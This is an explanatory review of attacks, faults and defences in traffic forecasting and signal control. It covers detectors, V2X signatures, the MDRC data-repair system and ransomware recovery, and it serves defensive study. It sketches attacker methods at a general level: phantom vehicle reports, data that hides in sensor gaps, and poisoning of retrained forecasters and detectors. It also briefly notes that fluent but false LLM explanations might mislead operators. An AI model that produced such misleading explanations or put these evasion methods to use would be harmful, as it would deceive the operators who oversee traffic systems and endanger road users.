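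On May 29, 2025, a similar error made Google Maps show motorways all over Germany as closed for a few hours at the start of a public holiday. Engadget's *Google Maps falsely told drivers in Germany that roads across the country were closed* (2025) describes jams as drivers looked for other routes, and notes that it wasn't clear whether the app had simply malfunctioned. Some drivers contacted the police because they feared a terrorist attack or a hack, according to GovTech's *Why did Google Maps falsely say most of the German autobahns were closed?* They could have learned from another map app that the roads were open, but not why Google's map was wrong.

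Road operators also have trouble telling an attack from a fault. 9colonne's *Phantom closure on the Brenner highway* reports that Google Maps showed a closure on Italy's A22, and that the motorway's operator confirmed there wasn't one. Roadworks had narrowed the carriageway, so the false closure may have started as a true report that a person or software misread.

Users also can't always tell what has failed from what they see. In July 2026 a bug removed the coloured traffic lines from Google Maps for many users, but the traffic data and route calculations kept working, according to Android Authority's *It's not just you* (2026).

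### Five causes of one symptom

Suppose a forecasting model predicts a jam and a routing app sends drivers another way. The table lists five possible causes. One of them, model drift, is a gradual loss of accuracy when traffic changes but the model isn't updated, for example after a new bridge opens.

| Cause | Evidence that would point to it | Who usually holds the evidence |
| --- | --- | --- |
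| A real crash | Stopped vehicles on camera, emergency calls, low speeds from several kinds of sensor | Police, traffic management centre |
| A broken detector | One detector disagrees with nearby cameras and phones, or its value is stuck or missing | City maintenance staff |
| Model drift | Forecasts get worse over weeks, while the readings stay accurate | Forecasting company |
| A software update | Errors begin when a new version goes live, often in many places at once | Software vendor |
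| False data | Reports of slow vehicles that no camera or loop confirms, from accounts or devices with an odd history | App company, or whoever runs the roadside receivers |

An engineer with good records could narrow down the cause by rerunning the forecast on the same readings with last month's version of the model. If the older version predicts free-flowing traffic, the update or retraining is probably the cause. If both versions predict a jam, the cause is more likely to be the readings, which the engineer can check against a camera or another independent sensor. A queue on camera suggests a crash or ordinary congestion.

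If the camera shows an open road, the readings were wrong, but the camera can't show whether someone falsified them. A stuck value suggests a fault, though an attacker could copy that pattern. To find the cause, investigators would need records of logins, device settings and user accounts, which the traffic centre often doesn't have.

Faults are common enough that an attack could be mistaken for one. Li, Chen and Jin (2026), in *Explaining spatial information flow in short-term traffic forecasting models*, used a year of records from 498 loop detectors on England's main roads. About 10.5 percent of the vehicle counts were missing, and a few detectors were out of action for whole weeks. With one record per detector every 15 minutes, that is about 5,000 missing counts a day, too many for an operator to check each one as a possible attack.

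### A forecast that changes the traffic

Waiting to see whether a forecast comes true is much less useful for traffic than for weather, because drivers act on traffic forecasts and can change the outcome.

Suppose an app forecasts 20 mph on a road near a stadium, half of the drivers go another way, and detectors then record 55 mph. If a large crowd was about to leave the stadium, the forecast may have been right and the warning may have prevented the jam. If an attacker invented the slowdown, the road would have stayed clear anyway. The forecast and speed records are the same in both cases, and they don't show how fast traffic would have moved without the warning.

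Machine-learning researchers call this performative prediction, meaning that a prediction influences the outcome it is about. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in a survey titled *Performative Prediction*, say the field was founded by a 2020 paper of the same name by Perdomo and colleagues. The survey gives traffic as an example of a self-negating prediction, since drivers who hear that a road is clear will fill it. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues, 2026) uses the example of people leaving a concert who all follow an app onto the same small road.

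To find out what traffic would do without a warning, the app would have to warn nobody, and drivers would get stuck if the jam was real. Withholding the warning from a random tenth of drivers wouldn't be enough. Many of the others would already have left the road, so the speeds of the unwarned drivers would only show what happens when the app warns 90 percent of drivers.

Some evidence survives. Detectors at the stadium exits may have counted the crowd, and phone reports show what drivers were doing before the warning. These records are most useful if someone saves them before the app's users react.

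### Retraining on traffic that the forecast has changed

Some published forecasts do come true. In 1954, the economists Grunberg and Modigliani, and separately Herbert Simon, showed that at least one prediction will match its own outcome if the outcome changes smoothly with the prediction and both stay within the same fixed limits.

For example, suppose that the real travel time on a road is

y = 24 − 0.5ŷ

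where ŷ is the time the app displays, in minutes. A longer displayed time drives more people away, so the real time falls. If the app shows 20 minutes, the trip takes 14. Only a display of 16 minutes comes true.

Now suppose the operator updates the display each day to match the last measured time. The display goes from 20 to 14, 17 and 15.5 minutes, and its distance from 16 halves each time. Perdomo and colleagues proved a general version of this for retrained models. Retraining settles down if

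ε < γ / β

ε measures how far the data shift when the model changes, β measures how strongly a shift in the data changes the training signal, and γ measures how sharply the training error rises away from its lowest point. After k rounds, the remaining distance is at most (εβ/γ)^k times the original distance. In the example, εβ/γ is 0.5.

If drivers react more strongly, so that y = 40 − 1.5ŷ, a displayed time of 17 minutes leads to successive times of 14.5, 18.25 and about 12.6 minutes. The swings grow even without an attack. Out-of-date travel times can have a similar effect, according to *Obscuring digital route choice information prevents delay-induced congestion* (2021). A sudden jam on a recommended detour is therefore weak evidence of an attack.

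Even when retraining stops changing a model, the model may be bad. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare a stable model to an echo chamber, because the data it helps to create give no reason to change it. *Agentic Digital Twins* (2026) similarly argues that a navigation system can look good because it has shaped the traffic used to judge it. For instance, an app that wrongly treats a side road as slow sends few drivers there, so it may receive too few reports to reveal the mistake.

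Retraining can also make a past attack hard to find. Hourly retraining creates 168 versions of a forecaster a week, and an attacker's false readings may be part of the training data for most of them. A gradual change in the forecasts could then be drift, poisoning or a correct response to changed traffic. Attack detectors retrained on live data have the same weakness, since an attacker who corrupts that data can make them classify a later attack as normal.

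### A game between an attacker and a detector

An adaptive attacker will try to make false data look like ordinary traffic. Eghtesad and colleagues (2026) therefore treat detection as a game in which each side chooses its strategy knowing that the other will respond.

The attacker can add a false delay to any road at each time step. Each vehicle then picks its next road with probability

P(road) = e^(−θC) / (sum of e^(−θC) over all available roads)

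where C is the displayed travel time to the destination by that road and θ is how strictly drivers follow the display. If θ is 0.5 and two roads show 10 and 12 minutes, 73 percent of drivers take the first. If the attacker adds 4 minutes to the first road, only 27 percent do.

The detector sees the displayed travel times and their recent history, but not the true times. At each step it either raises an alarm or does nothing. A correct alarm ends the attack, because the model assumes that the operator can then block all further false data. The detector tries to minimise

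total travel time + C_f × number of false alarms

where C_f is the cost of one false alarm. Without this cost, the best strategy would be to raise an alarm at every step. The attacker tries to maximise total travel time. It has no fixed budget, but a larger false delay is easier to detect.

Neither side should be completely predictable. The table gives a made-up example, with the extra vehicle-hours that each combination would cause:

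| | Detector looks for sudden changes | Detector looks for gradual changes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Sudden attack | 20 | 80 |
| Gradual attack | 60 | 20 |

A city that always looked for sudden changes would lose 60 vehicle-hours once the attacker noticed. If it looks for sudden changes 60 percent of the time, chosen at random, it loses an average of 44 whichever attack it faces:

0.6 × 20 + 0.4 × 80 = 44
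0.6 × 60 + 0.4 × 20 = 44

The attacker's best response is to use the sudden attack 40 percent of the time. The two sides' strategies then form a Nash equilibrium, in which neither side can do better by changing its strategy alone.

A real road network allows too many strategies to list, so Eghtesad and colleagues build the table gradually using policy-space response oracles (PSRO). The method starts with an attacker that never attacks and a detector that never raises an alarm. Reinforcement learning then trains a new attacker against the current detector, and a new detector against the current mix of attackers. The program adds both to the table, calculates the new equilibrium and repeats the process. This would reach the true equilibrium if training always found the best reply. Reinforcement learning only approximates the best reply, but the researchers report that the process settled after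 a few rounds.

The mathematics requires one side's loss to equal the other's gain, apart from costs that the opponent can't influence. The researchers treat false alarms as such a cost, which isn't quite right, because an alarm is false only if no attack is under way, and the attacker decides when to attack.

### The results, and what normal traffic meant

The method was tested on the Sioux Falls road network and two artificial ones. The simpler attacks either put the most delay on the busiest roads or added random delays in one part of the network. The main detector used for comparison learned the usual pattern of travel times and raised an alarm when recent times were too unlikely under that pattern.

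| Network | Travel time above normal, with the detector | Attacker's lead over the best simpler attack | Detector's lead over the best rival |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 6 junctions, 16 roads | 35% | 19% | 4% |
| 20 junctions, 55 roads | 24% | 11% | 34% |
| Sioux Falls: 24 junctions, 76 roads | 38% | 22% | 14% |

The results section describes the detector as limiting the travel-time deviations in the first column "by" these percentages, while the conclusion describes it as limiting them "to" 34 percent. "To" is probably correct because the comparison is with normal traffic, which would mean travel time still rose by a quarter to more than a third under the worst attack. The conclusion also gives the approach a 22 percent lead over its rivals, but in Sioux Falls that was the attacker's lead, and the detector's was 14 percent.

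The differences between strategies are unlikely to be due to chance, since each comparison used 64 simulated runs and gave a p-value of 0.0002. The detector also worked on the simpler attacks, though it had not been trained on them. As in the group's 2023 study, the simulated attacker knew far more than a real one would, which probably exaggerates the harm.

However, the study offers little evidence that the detector can tell an attack from an accident. The researchers argue that the penalty for false alarms should teach it to ignore ordinary congestion, but the experiments they describe include no crashes, public events or broken sensors. The number of vehicles on each trip varied by only 0.05 percent, or one vehicle in 2,000. Normal days in the simulation were almost identical, so an unusual day was much easier to spot than it would be in a real city.

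### Recognising a hacked signal from traffic alone

An intruder who takes over a signal controller may leave evidence in the network records, but transport staff can't always access them. *Machine Learning for Cyber-Attack Identification from Traffic Flows* (Zhou, Jacquet and colleagues, 2025) tested whether traffic measurements alone could reveal an attack.

Researchers simulated Daytona Beach, Florida, with a small virtual computer for each signal controller. At the city's busiest junction, an attacker turned the lights all red or all green at random for an hour. The researchers recorded traffic statistics every ten seconds and trained several models to classify each period as normal or hacked.

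The best conventional method, a random forest, was right 75.7 percent of the time. A neural network reached 81.5 percent with a 10-second window and 78.4 percent with a 20-second window. The abstract gives 85 percent, a figure that doesn't appear in the detailed results. The most useful clues were the longest time any vehicle stood still and the total length of the queues.

Those clues are also signs of ordinary congestion. In a two-dimensional plot of the data, the attacks and the normal traffic were mixed almost evenly. Accuracy can also mislead when one class is more common. If 70 percent of the periods were normal, a program that labeled every period normal would be right 70 percent of the time.

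The simulation leaves out the hardest cases to detect, such as the small timing changes that Ghena and colleagues thought would go unnoticed. The simulated attacks would be easier to notice, because a conflict monitor would normally stop an all-green display and drivers would soon report lights stuck on red. The model was trained only to separate hacked traffic from normal traffic, so it would probably classify a controller fault that turned every light red as an attack. Zhou and colleagues recommend combining traffic data with direct monitoring of the controllers and their network.

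Checking a junction every ten seconds means 8,640 checks a day. If the neural network misjudged normal traffic at its overall error rate, it would raise about 1,600 false alarms a day at that junction.

### Ninety-four false alarms a day

A much more accurate detector would still raise many false alarms across a whole city. A network the size of PEMS-BAY has 325 sensors. Checking each one every five minutes means 288 checks per sensor per day:

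325 × 288 = 93,600 checks a day
93,600 × 0.001 = 93.6 false alarms a day

A false-alarm rate of 0.1 percent therefore produces about 94 false alarms a day, or one every 15 minutes. If each takes ten minutes to investigate, staff spend nearly 16 hours a day on them.

Almost none of the alarms would be real. Suppose an attacker falsifies five sensors for one hour a year, affecting 60 checks, and the detector catches 90 percent of them. That gives 54 true alarms a year against about 34,000 false ones, so only about one alarm in 630 is real. To limit false alarms to one a day, the city would need a false-alarm rate of about 0.001 percent. A detector for physically odd readings, like Zhang's, has to meet the same rate to be useful across a city.

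One remedy is to alert staff only when a sensor fails three checks in a row. If false alarms were independent, the chance of three in a row would be 0.001³, and the city would see one about every 29 years. But the cause of a false alarm usually lasts longer than five minutes. If each failed check has a 50 percent chance of leading to another, the calculation becomes

93,600 × 0.001 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 23.4 alarms a day

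That is a quarter as many as before, but it adds a ten-minute delay. In the earlier two-route example, the attack wasted 142 vehicle-hours every hour, so it would waste about 24 vehicle-hours during the delay. Ten minutes could matter far more for an ambulance.

Staff can also group alarms from neighbouring sensors into one incident, which saves work when a single crash sets off ten sensors. Ignoring any alarm that no neighbouring sensor shares is riskier, because it would filter out an attack on one sensor along with many broken detectors. An attack that lowers the readings along a whole stretch of road to imitate a queue would still pass through the filter, and might look more like a crash.

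Fung, Zeng and Bauer (2024), in *Attributions for ML-based ICS Anomaly Detection*, surveyed seven people who work with industrial control systems (ICS). Three described excessive false alarms that sent staff on "wild goose chases", and two said alarms came with too little information to trace the cause.

### Missing records and several vendors

In a typical city, one company may collect phone data, another may run the traffic forecasting model, and a third may supply the signal controllers. Each can check its own part and find nothing wrong. The forecasting company can show that its model responded normally to the readings it received, and the controller supplier can show that its controller responded normally to the forecast.

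Even one company's data may come from many sources. After the false closures of 2025, a Google spokesperson told a German newspaper that the information in Google Maps came from outside providers, public sources and users, according to an Engadget report quoted by Slashdot. An investigator would need to know which source supplied each closure.

To reconstruct an incident, a city would need at least the following records:

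- the individual reports, from before the software combined them into one speed per road
- the exact version of the forecaster, and the data used to train it
- each forecast, and the advice that drivers received
- every change to signal timings or device settings, with the account that made it.

Individual reports matter because a combined speed of 25 mph could come from ten slow phones or one broken loop detector. But keeping them puts privacy at risk, since they can reveal where people live and work. An app company that deletes them to protect its users also deletes evidence of fake reports.

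The clocks used to timestamp the records also have to agree. Suppose a false report arrives at 8:00, the forecast changes at 8:01 and a real queue forms on the detour at 8:04. If the clock on the detour's detector is five minutes slow, the records will show the queue at 7:59, before the report that caused it. An investigator might then conclude that the forecaster had responded correctly to real congestion.

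### Can explanation tools find the cause?

Some tools estimate which inputs most influenced a model's output. If they worked well, an operator could use them to identify the sensors that led a model to predict a traffic jam, then send someone to inspect those sensors. Researchers have measured, mostly in water systems, how often such tools find the right sensor.

Fung and colleagues tested methods for explaining anomaly alarms on 156 manipulations of sensors and equipment, 67 from two water test plants in Singapore and 89 from a simulated chemical plant. The alarms came from five anomaly detectors trained on normal operation. The simplest method listed the sensors and devices whose values differed most from the expected ones.

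The manipulated item was at the top of the list in only 8 to 39 percent of detected attacks, depending on the detector. With the best detector for this purpose, it was missing from the top ten in about a third of cases. More sophisticated explanation tools did worse on average when the alarm was raised.

The main difficulty was timing. One attack falsified a chemical sensor's readings, and the detector took more than 100 seconds to raise an alarm. By then, other parts of the plant had responded to the false value and looked abnormal too. Producing an explanation very early is also difficult, because most of the data still come from normal operation.

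The tools gave better results when their data started at the exact moment of the attack. With one detector, a tool called LEMNA ranked the manipulated item about 6th out of 50 on average, up from about 12th. An operator wouldn't know that moment during an attack, but might work it out afterwards from saved data. The tools also worked about as well on attacks that the detector had missed, which is another reason to keep records.

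A traffic system would probably have the same timing problem. A tool that looks at the data half an hour later may flag sensors that are correctly reporting real queues formed by diverted drivers.

Newer tools are better but still unreliable. *Conditional Attribution for Root Cause Analysis in Time-Series Anomaly Detection* (Mishra, Patil and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that replaces one sensor's values during a suspicious period with values from similar periods of normal operation, then measures how far the alarm score falls. A large fall suggests that the sensor is responsible.

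On one of the Singapore water datasets, which has 51 sensors and devices, this method placed an average of 54 percent of the true causes among its top three suspects. The best earlier method managed 39 percent. KernelSHAP, a widely used explanation tool, managed 5.5 percent, about the same as picking three at random:

3 / 51 = 5.9 percent

The anomaly detector used for these results flagged 90 percent of the attacked data, so detecting a problem was much easier than identifying it.

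Explanations of traffic forecasters are harder to check, because nobody has a list of correct answers. Li, Chen and Jin built a forecaster that records how much each sensor's estimate draws on its neighbours:

new state = (1 − ρ) × own state + ρ × neighbours' state

If ρ is 0.3, 30 percent comes from the neighbours. The value of ρ was higher on busier roads and followed the daily and weekly pattern of traffic. This seems plausible, since a jam on a busy road affects the next one sooner. But the model calculates ρ partly from each sensor's own recent traffic, so the pattern doesn't prove that the busy roads depended on their neighbours.

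The researchers then removed parts of the model to see which ones it needed. It has two layers that share information between roads. When they penalised the model for using neighbouring roads, one layer stopped using them first, which suggested that the other mattered more. But removing either layer alone did not reduce the model's accuracy, while removing both made it much worse. An engineer who judged the layers by how much they used neighbouring roads could have wrongly concluded that one of them was essential.

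A tool that is often wrong may still help if the operator knows its error rate. Fung and colleagues asked their seven participants to rate hypothetical lists of ten suspects from 1 (not at all useful) to 5 (extremely useful). The average rating was 4.3 if the list missed the true cause 5 percent of the time, 2.9 at 20 percent and 1.6 at 40 percent. A list of all 34 sensors and devices, which could never miss the cause, scored 2.4. These are opinions from a very small group, and the researchers did not time the participants on a real diagnosis.

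Explanations can also make people trust a wrong answer. *A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow* (2025) describes an experiment with more than 1,500 people. Those who saw explanations were more likely to accept the AI's decisions, including incorrect ones, and their final decisions were no more accurate. The participants weren't traffic operators, who may be more sceptical or more rushed.

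Language models can turn a list of suspect sensors into a fluent account of what went wrong, which may make an error harder to notice. *Triggers and Diagnostics for LLM-Based Interpretability Failures in Active Inference Agents* (2026) assumes, without testing it, that a well-written but false explanation would mislead an operator. The paper suggests that even a study in which about ten people tried to pick out the corrupted cases could show whether this is true.

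## How traffic control continues when its data cannot be trusted

A false vehicle report has to get past several defences before it can change a traffic light. Roadside equipment checks the report's digital signature, and other software checks whether its contents are physically possible and match the city's own sensor data. If bad data still get through, a repair system may correct them before the signal controller uses them. As a last resort, the city can switch to a fixed-time plan or direct traffic by hand.

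Some of these defences cause delays of their own, which can be longer than those from the attack.

### What a signature proves

*A Security Credential Management System for V2X Communications* (Brecht, Therriault and colleagues, 2018) describes a leading US design for signed vehicle messages. Each vehicle broadcasts its position and speed up to ten times a second and signs each message with a secret key. A certificate shows that the key belongs to an approved device. The receiver can confirm that an approved device sent the message and that nobody altered it on the way, but not that the reported position is true.

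If a car always used the same certificate, anyone with enough radio receivers could follow it around town. The design therefore gives each car at least 20 certificates, all valid in the same week, and the car switches between them, perhaps every five minutes. An earlier trial gave every certificate its own five-minute slot, which takes 105,120 certificates per car each year. More than 95 percent of them would expire unused because most cars are on the road for less than an hour a day.

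The weekly batch of certificates saves storage but helps an attacker. Someone who compromises one car's radio unit could pose as 20 cars at once, the same number of phantom vehicles the attacker in Cologne could add at the limit of ten per lane. *SECMACE* (2017) describes the usual remedy of issuing certificates whose lifetimes don't overlap and using secure hardware that signs with only one at a time. It also proposes an issuing method that prevents this impersonation without the secure hardware.

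When the authorities identify a misbehaving device, they add it to a revocation list, and receivers then reject its messages. *The Key to Intelligent Transportation* (2016) points out that the device's certificates keep working until receivers get the updated list. If a receiver updates its list once a day, it may accept the attacker's messages for up to 24 more hours.

Brecht and colleagues do not settle how to identify such a device. The risk assessment behind their design also covered only warnings to drivers, not traffic control. The main risk it identified was that drivers would switch the system off after too many false warnings.

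### Comparing reports with cameras and normal driving

*Detecting Data Spoofing in Connected Vehicle based Intelligent Traffic Signal Control*, by Shen, Wan and colleagues, describes a detector for the attacks on I-SIG, the US signal system that a single phantom car could mislead. The detector first compares each car's reported position with roadside camera footage. The cameras reach about 91 metres, but the radio reaches more than 300. The fake cars in those attacks usually claimed to be near the edge of radio range, where the cameras cannot check them.

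Beyond the cameras, the detector estimates where a car should be from the position of the car ahead:

spacing = v × τ + d

Here v is the speed, τ the driver's reaction time and d the gap drivers leave when stopped. At 15 metres per second, with a reaction time of 1.5 seconds and a gap of 8 metres, the spacing is 30.5 metres. If a camera confirms a car 80 metres from the junction, a car following it should be about 110 metres from the junction. A car with an empty road ahead should be driving at about the speed limit, so a report that it is crawling looks suspicious.

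Honest drivers sometimes behave oddly too, so the detector recalculates the signal plan without each of the five most suspicious cars, one at a time. If the total delay is 1,000 seconds with a car and 640 without it, that car accounts for 36 percent of the delay, which is a strong sign that its report is false.

When every vehicle sent reports, the detector caught all the attacks and raised no false alarms. When 25 to 75 percent of vehicles sent reports, it caught at least 95 percent of attacks with a false-alarm rate of 7 percent. At a false-alarm rate of 1 percent, it caught only 70 to 79 percent. I-SIG made roughly 60 to 130 plans an hour in these simulations, so a 7 percent rate means between four and nine false alarms an hour at one junction.

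That would be too many for staff to investigate, but software could leave the suspect car out of the next plan. This might even shorten the total delay, because many of the false alarms came from honest drivers who had stopped in an empty lane to merge into the queue beside it. I-SIG treated each of them as the end of a long queue.

Shen and colleagues tested the detector only against the two attacks they had designed it to catch, not against an attacker who adapts to it. A fake car that kept a normal distance from the car ahead would probably evade the detector, but it would do less harm, because a fake car usually had to be more than 18 metres from its expected position to cause a large delay.

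Cameras would have been especially useful in Cologne, where the phantom vehicles were supposedly queuing at the stop line. At I-SIG's estimate of 6.56 metres per vehicle, ten phantoms would fill 66 metres of lane, and a camera with a range of 91 metres would show that this stretch was empty.

A city's own sensors also make mistakes. *Empowering Microscopic Traffic Simulators with Realistic Perception using Surrogate Sensor Models* (2025) simulated I-SIG at a junction in Singapore with a realistic model of lidar, which detects vehicles with laser light. In most scenarios, delays were substantially longer than with idealised sensors. If a car reports a position where the lidar detects nothing, the report may be false, or a lorry may be blocking the lidar's view of the car.

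### Attacks that hide in missing data

Vehicle data often have gaps because buildings block radio signals and equipment fails. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Misbehavior Detection Under Partially Observable V2X Data*, Sedar and Kalalas (2026) tested whether an attacker could hide in those gaps. The attacker filled the gaps with plausible values based on the averages for honest traffic.

A detector trained by reinforcement learning, which evaluates each message using earlier ones, missed the attack in 58 to 78 percent of attempts. A detector made of many decision trees missed it in 0.3 to 35 percent. The first detector's overall accuracy stayed around 90 percent, so a city that checked only that figure wouldn't have noticed the problem.

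The decision trees did worse when the attacker instead replaced values in complete data. Their F1 score, which reflects both missed attacks and false alarms and is 1 for a perfect detector, fell from 0.98 to 0.83 as they began to flag many legitimate vehicles. The other detector's score was still 0.93 under the strongest version of this attack. Because the two detectors fail in different ways, a city might detect attacks better by using both, but the study didn't test them together. It also tested these attacks only on vehicles that reported random speeds.

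### How MDRC rebuilds the traffic state

Rejecting a bad reading leaves the signal controller with missing data. MDRC, a repair system by Li and colleagues, replaces the bad data with an estimate of the true traffic without requiring changes to the controller.

It uses a diffusion model. During training, the researchers add random noise to clean traffic readings and teach a neural network to predict the noise. To repair a suspect reading, the network also looks at the last few traffic states and the previous signal phase. It predicts the noise and removes it:

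clean estimate = (x − √(1 − a) × e) / √a

Here x is the suspect reading, e is the predicted noise, and a shows how much of the true signal remains, with 1 meaning all of it. Suppose the true value is 1.0 on the model's scale, the noise is 0.5 and a is 0.64. The suspect reading is then 0.8 × 1.0 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 1.1. If the network predicts the noise correctly, the estimate is

(1.1 − 0.6 × 0.5) / 0.8 = 1.0

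If the network predicts noise of 0.4, the estimate is 1.075. The first estimate is often rough, so the method adds back a smaller amount of the predicted noise and repeats the calculation. Many diffusion models do this in many small steps, but MDRC skips most of them. Repairs took about 30 to 160 milliseconds in the simulations.

When some sensors are dead, MDRC keeps the readings from the working ones and fills in only the rest. At each step it puts the known readings back so that the estimated values fit them. The result is an estimate of normal traffic on the unseen road, so it could easily omit an unusual queue there, such as one after a crash.

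A separate training method helps the model to work in new cities. Starting from one shared set of weights, the researchers train a copy of the model briefly on each city's data, then move the shared weights part of the way towards the average result:

new θ = θ + μ × average of (φ − θ)

θ is a shared weight, φ is its value after training on one city, and μ is the size of the move. If θ is 2.0, two cities change it to 3.0 and 2.4, and μ is 0.1, the new value is 2.07. After many rounds, the shared weights are a good starting point for a new city, which then needs only a small amount of its own data.

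### How much the repair helped

MDRC reduced average travel time by 6.77 percent under attack and by 12.75 percent when sensors failed, compared with RobustLight, an earlier repair system by some of the same researchers.

With MDRC's repair, the learned controllers beat a fixed-time plan in all 48 attack tests described earlier, whereas without it they did worse than the plan in 35. In one Jinan test, the average trip took 327 seconds with repair, 483 without it and 428 under the fixed plan.

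The repair can also make a good controller slightly worse. MaxPressure, the simple rule that had performed well despite bad readings, averaged 366 seconds under strong random noise in Hangzhou without repair and 374 seconds with it.

Losing half the sensors was a harder test. Without repair, every controller did worse than the fixed plan in all 15 cases. With MDRC, the controllers beat the fixed plan in nine cases but still did worse in the other six. In the worst case, the average trip took 912 seconds with MDRC and 369 seconds under the fixed plan.

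The results in new cities were mixed. The table shows one of the harder tests, in which the model had to repair data from a Hangzhou network it hadn't trained on. The fixed plan averaged 496 seconds there.

| Problem with the data | No repair | MDRC without local data | MDRC with 100 local samples |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Bell-curve noise | 513 | 684 | 354 |
| Uniform noise | 971 | 985 | 615 |
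| Attack that changes the chosen phase | 752 | 861 | 719 |
| Attack that steers towards poor situations | 507 | 679 | 369 |
| A quarter of sensors missing | 418 | 324 | 375 |

Without local data, MDRC made travel times longer under all four attacks. With 100 local samples, it helped against all four, but the fixed plan was still better against two of them. On a second Hangzhou dataset, the model helped against three of the four attacks even without local data. A city would therefore need to test the repair on its own streets and keep some data it knows is clean.

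### What the hardware run measured

The test rig combined four roadside radars, a small computer at the junction, a server and a commercial signal controller. The junction computer checked each recommended phase and its timing before passing it to the signal controller, which enforced its own limits.

During 9.16 hours, the system delivered 32,319 of 32,388 decisions, or 99.79 percent. The 69 failures average one every eight minutes, but the percentage doesn't show whether they were spread out or consecutive. A single missed decision matters little in a system that makes one every second, while 69 in a row would be more serious.

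The log measured how reliably data and commands travelled between the sensors and the controller. The researchers timed the repair separately, at about 28 milliseconds, and added 10 milliseconds for the rest of the path. The 99.79 percent figure is therefore good evidence that the equipment can keep up, but not that MDRC would repair the data during an attack on a real street.

Another test used an hour of real measurements from 12 detector channels, with half of them hidden. MDRC recovered much of the missing pattern and was more accurate after training on some local data.

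### Someone else has to find the bad data

MDRC relies on another system to detect attacks and flag the bad readings. In the main tests, the researchers applied it directly to data they had corrupted themselves.

They also simulated a detector that noticed only some of the missing sensors. With half the sensors missing, the average trip in Jinan took 704 seconds without repair, 485 if the detector found 60 percent of the missing sensors, and 386 if it found 80 percent. The fixed plan averaged 428 seconds in the main tests, so the repair was worth using only with the better detector. In Hangzhou, the average trip took at least 536 seconds even with the better detector, compared with 496 under the fixed plan.

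This simulated detector never flagged a working sensor by mistake. Li and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't test false alarms, which would make MDRC replace good readings with estimates. A missing reading is also much easier to notice than a false one. If no detector flags the false readings behind a plausible phantom queue, MDRC won't repair them.

None of the attacks, including the two that queried the controller, was designed to get past MDRC's repair of false readings. An adaptive attacker might look for false data that the model would accept as normal traffic.

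### When a fixed-time plan is the better choice

Switching to a fixed-time plan prevents false data from affecting the signals but brings back the ordinary delay that the live controller was meant to reduce. Whether to switch depends on how likely an attack is.

Let p be the probability that an attack is under way. H is the average delay with honest data, A is the delay under attack and F is the delay under the fixed plan. Keeping the live controller gives an expected delay of

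(1 − p) × H + p × A

Switching pays if F is smaller than this. When A is greater than H, that means

p > (F − H) / (A − H)

For the test by Saleh and colleagues in Cologne, with 20 phantom vehicles per lane, the threshold is

(38.9 − 5.3) / (27.2 − 5.3) = 1.53

A probability can't exceed 1, so switching would increase the average wait even if the operator were certain of an attack. The table applies the same formula to other cases. The I-SIG rows set the delay under the old signals at 100 and use the two published estimates of how much I-SIG reduces it.

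| Case | Honest data | Under attack | Fixed plan or old signals | Switch if p is above |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cologne, phantoms on one approach | 5.3 s | 27.2 s | 38.9 s | Never |
| Cologne, attacker can change every reading | 5.2 s | 56.4 s | 38.9 s | 66% |
| I-SIG, if it saves 26.6% | 73 | 123 | 100 | 53% |
| I-SIG, if it saves 16.33% | 84 | 141 | 100 | 29% |

An alarm alone may not be enough to reach these thresholds. Suppose attacks affect 1 percent of signal plans, and a detector catches 95 percent of them with a false-alarm rate of 7 percent. The probability that an alarm is real is

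(0.01 × 0.95) / (0.01 × 0.95 + 0.99 × 0.07) = 0.12

At a probability of 12 percent, switching wouldn't be worthwhile in any of the four cases. The probability would be much higher if a camera then showed an empty lane where the reports described a long queue.

If a city switched to a fixed plan automatically after every alarm, attackers could also trigger the switch on purpose. In Cologne, an attacker could do more harm by sending deliberately suspicious reports to force the junction onto its fixed plan than by faking a queue.

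The formula includes only average delay. An operator might still switch if the attack was holding up the road to a hospital, or if a queue was about to block the next junction. Instead of switching fully, the controller could ignore vehicle reports and use only loop detectors, or it could use repaired data. The operator could add the expected delay for each option to the same comparison.

### Limiting how fast the timings can change

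A controller that changes its timings gradually gives staff more time to notice false data. TRL's *SCOOT*, an early report on the adaptive system later used in London, describes adjusting signals in small, frequent steps that typically change the length of a green light by 1 to 4 seconds.

Suppose a phantom queue would justify extending a green light from 20 to 60 seconds. If the controller can add only 4 seconds per cycle, the change takes ten cycles, or about 13 minutes with an 80-second cycle. The learned controller in Cologne, by contrast, could respond within ten seconds.

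The same limit slows the response to a real crash, and an attacker can still cause the change by continuing to send false reports. Undoing the change may take another 13 minutes after the false reports stop.

Developers have reasons to loosen such limits. According to TRL Software's *SCOOT® Version History*, version 7 can make larger changes to green times and has logic for coping with failed loop detectors. The current version adds AI prediction, and more than 350 towns and cities use the system, according to TRL Software's *SCOOT®*. A controller that reacts faster to traffic will also react faster to false data unless it checks the data first.

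### Separate networks and working by hand

Keeping traffic equipment on a separate network helps keep intruders and malicious software in the city's offices away from the signals, but it doesn't stop false reports, because the traffic system has to accept reports from outside.

Colorado's transportation department benefited from this in February 2018. Attackers broke into a poorly protected test server within two days of its creation, after about 40,000 password attempts. They then used ransomware to lock about 1,300 workstations and 400 servers, according to TechTarget's *Colorado CISO details SamSam ransomware attack, recovery* (2020).

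The network's internal barriers kept the ransomware out of the traffic systems and the backups, according to the US Department of Transportation's (2019) summary of the state's report. Cameras and electronic message signs kept working on separate systems while office staff used pen and paper, as reported in a department statement in Tripwire's *Colorado Department of Transportation Shut Down 2K Computers after Ransomware Attack* (2018).

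Fort Scott, Kansas, shut down its main network after a ransomware attack in August 2026, but its public safety and industrial control systems were isolated from that network (Topping, 2026, *Fort Scott restores systems after ransomware attack*). The city had restored its systems by August 23. Suisun City, where the attack that month disrupted 911 call routing, took more than a month to return to regular operations (Jones, 2026, *Suisun City returns to regular operations weeks after disruptive malware attack*). The separate networks may not explain the whole difference, since the two attacks may have differed in other ways.

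Directing traffic by hand takes many people. Keeping one officer at each of 100 junctions for 16 hours a day would require 200 eight-hour shifts daily. Most cities could do this only at their most important junctions.

People also need to practice responding to cyberattacks. Colorado had a response plan but hadn't rehearsed it enough to use it with confidence. The ransomware had also locked the diagrams of the department's network, so the response teams had to redraw them from memory.

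### Returning to normal in stages

About a week after the attack, Colorado's team thought it had removed the ransomware and began to reconnect computers. That night, the team found new activity by the attackers and more infected machines. It then spent two weeks removing the threat and another two restoring services. More than 130 people worked on site, and the recovery cost $1.7 million.

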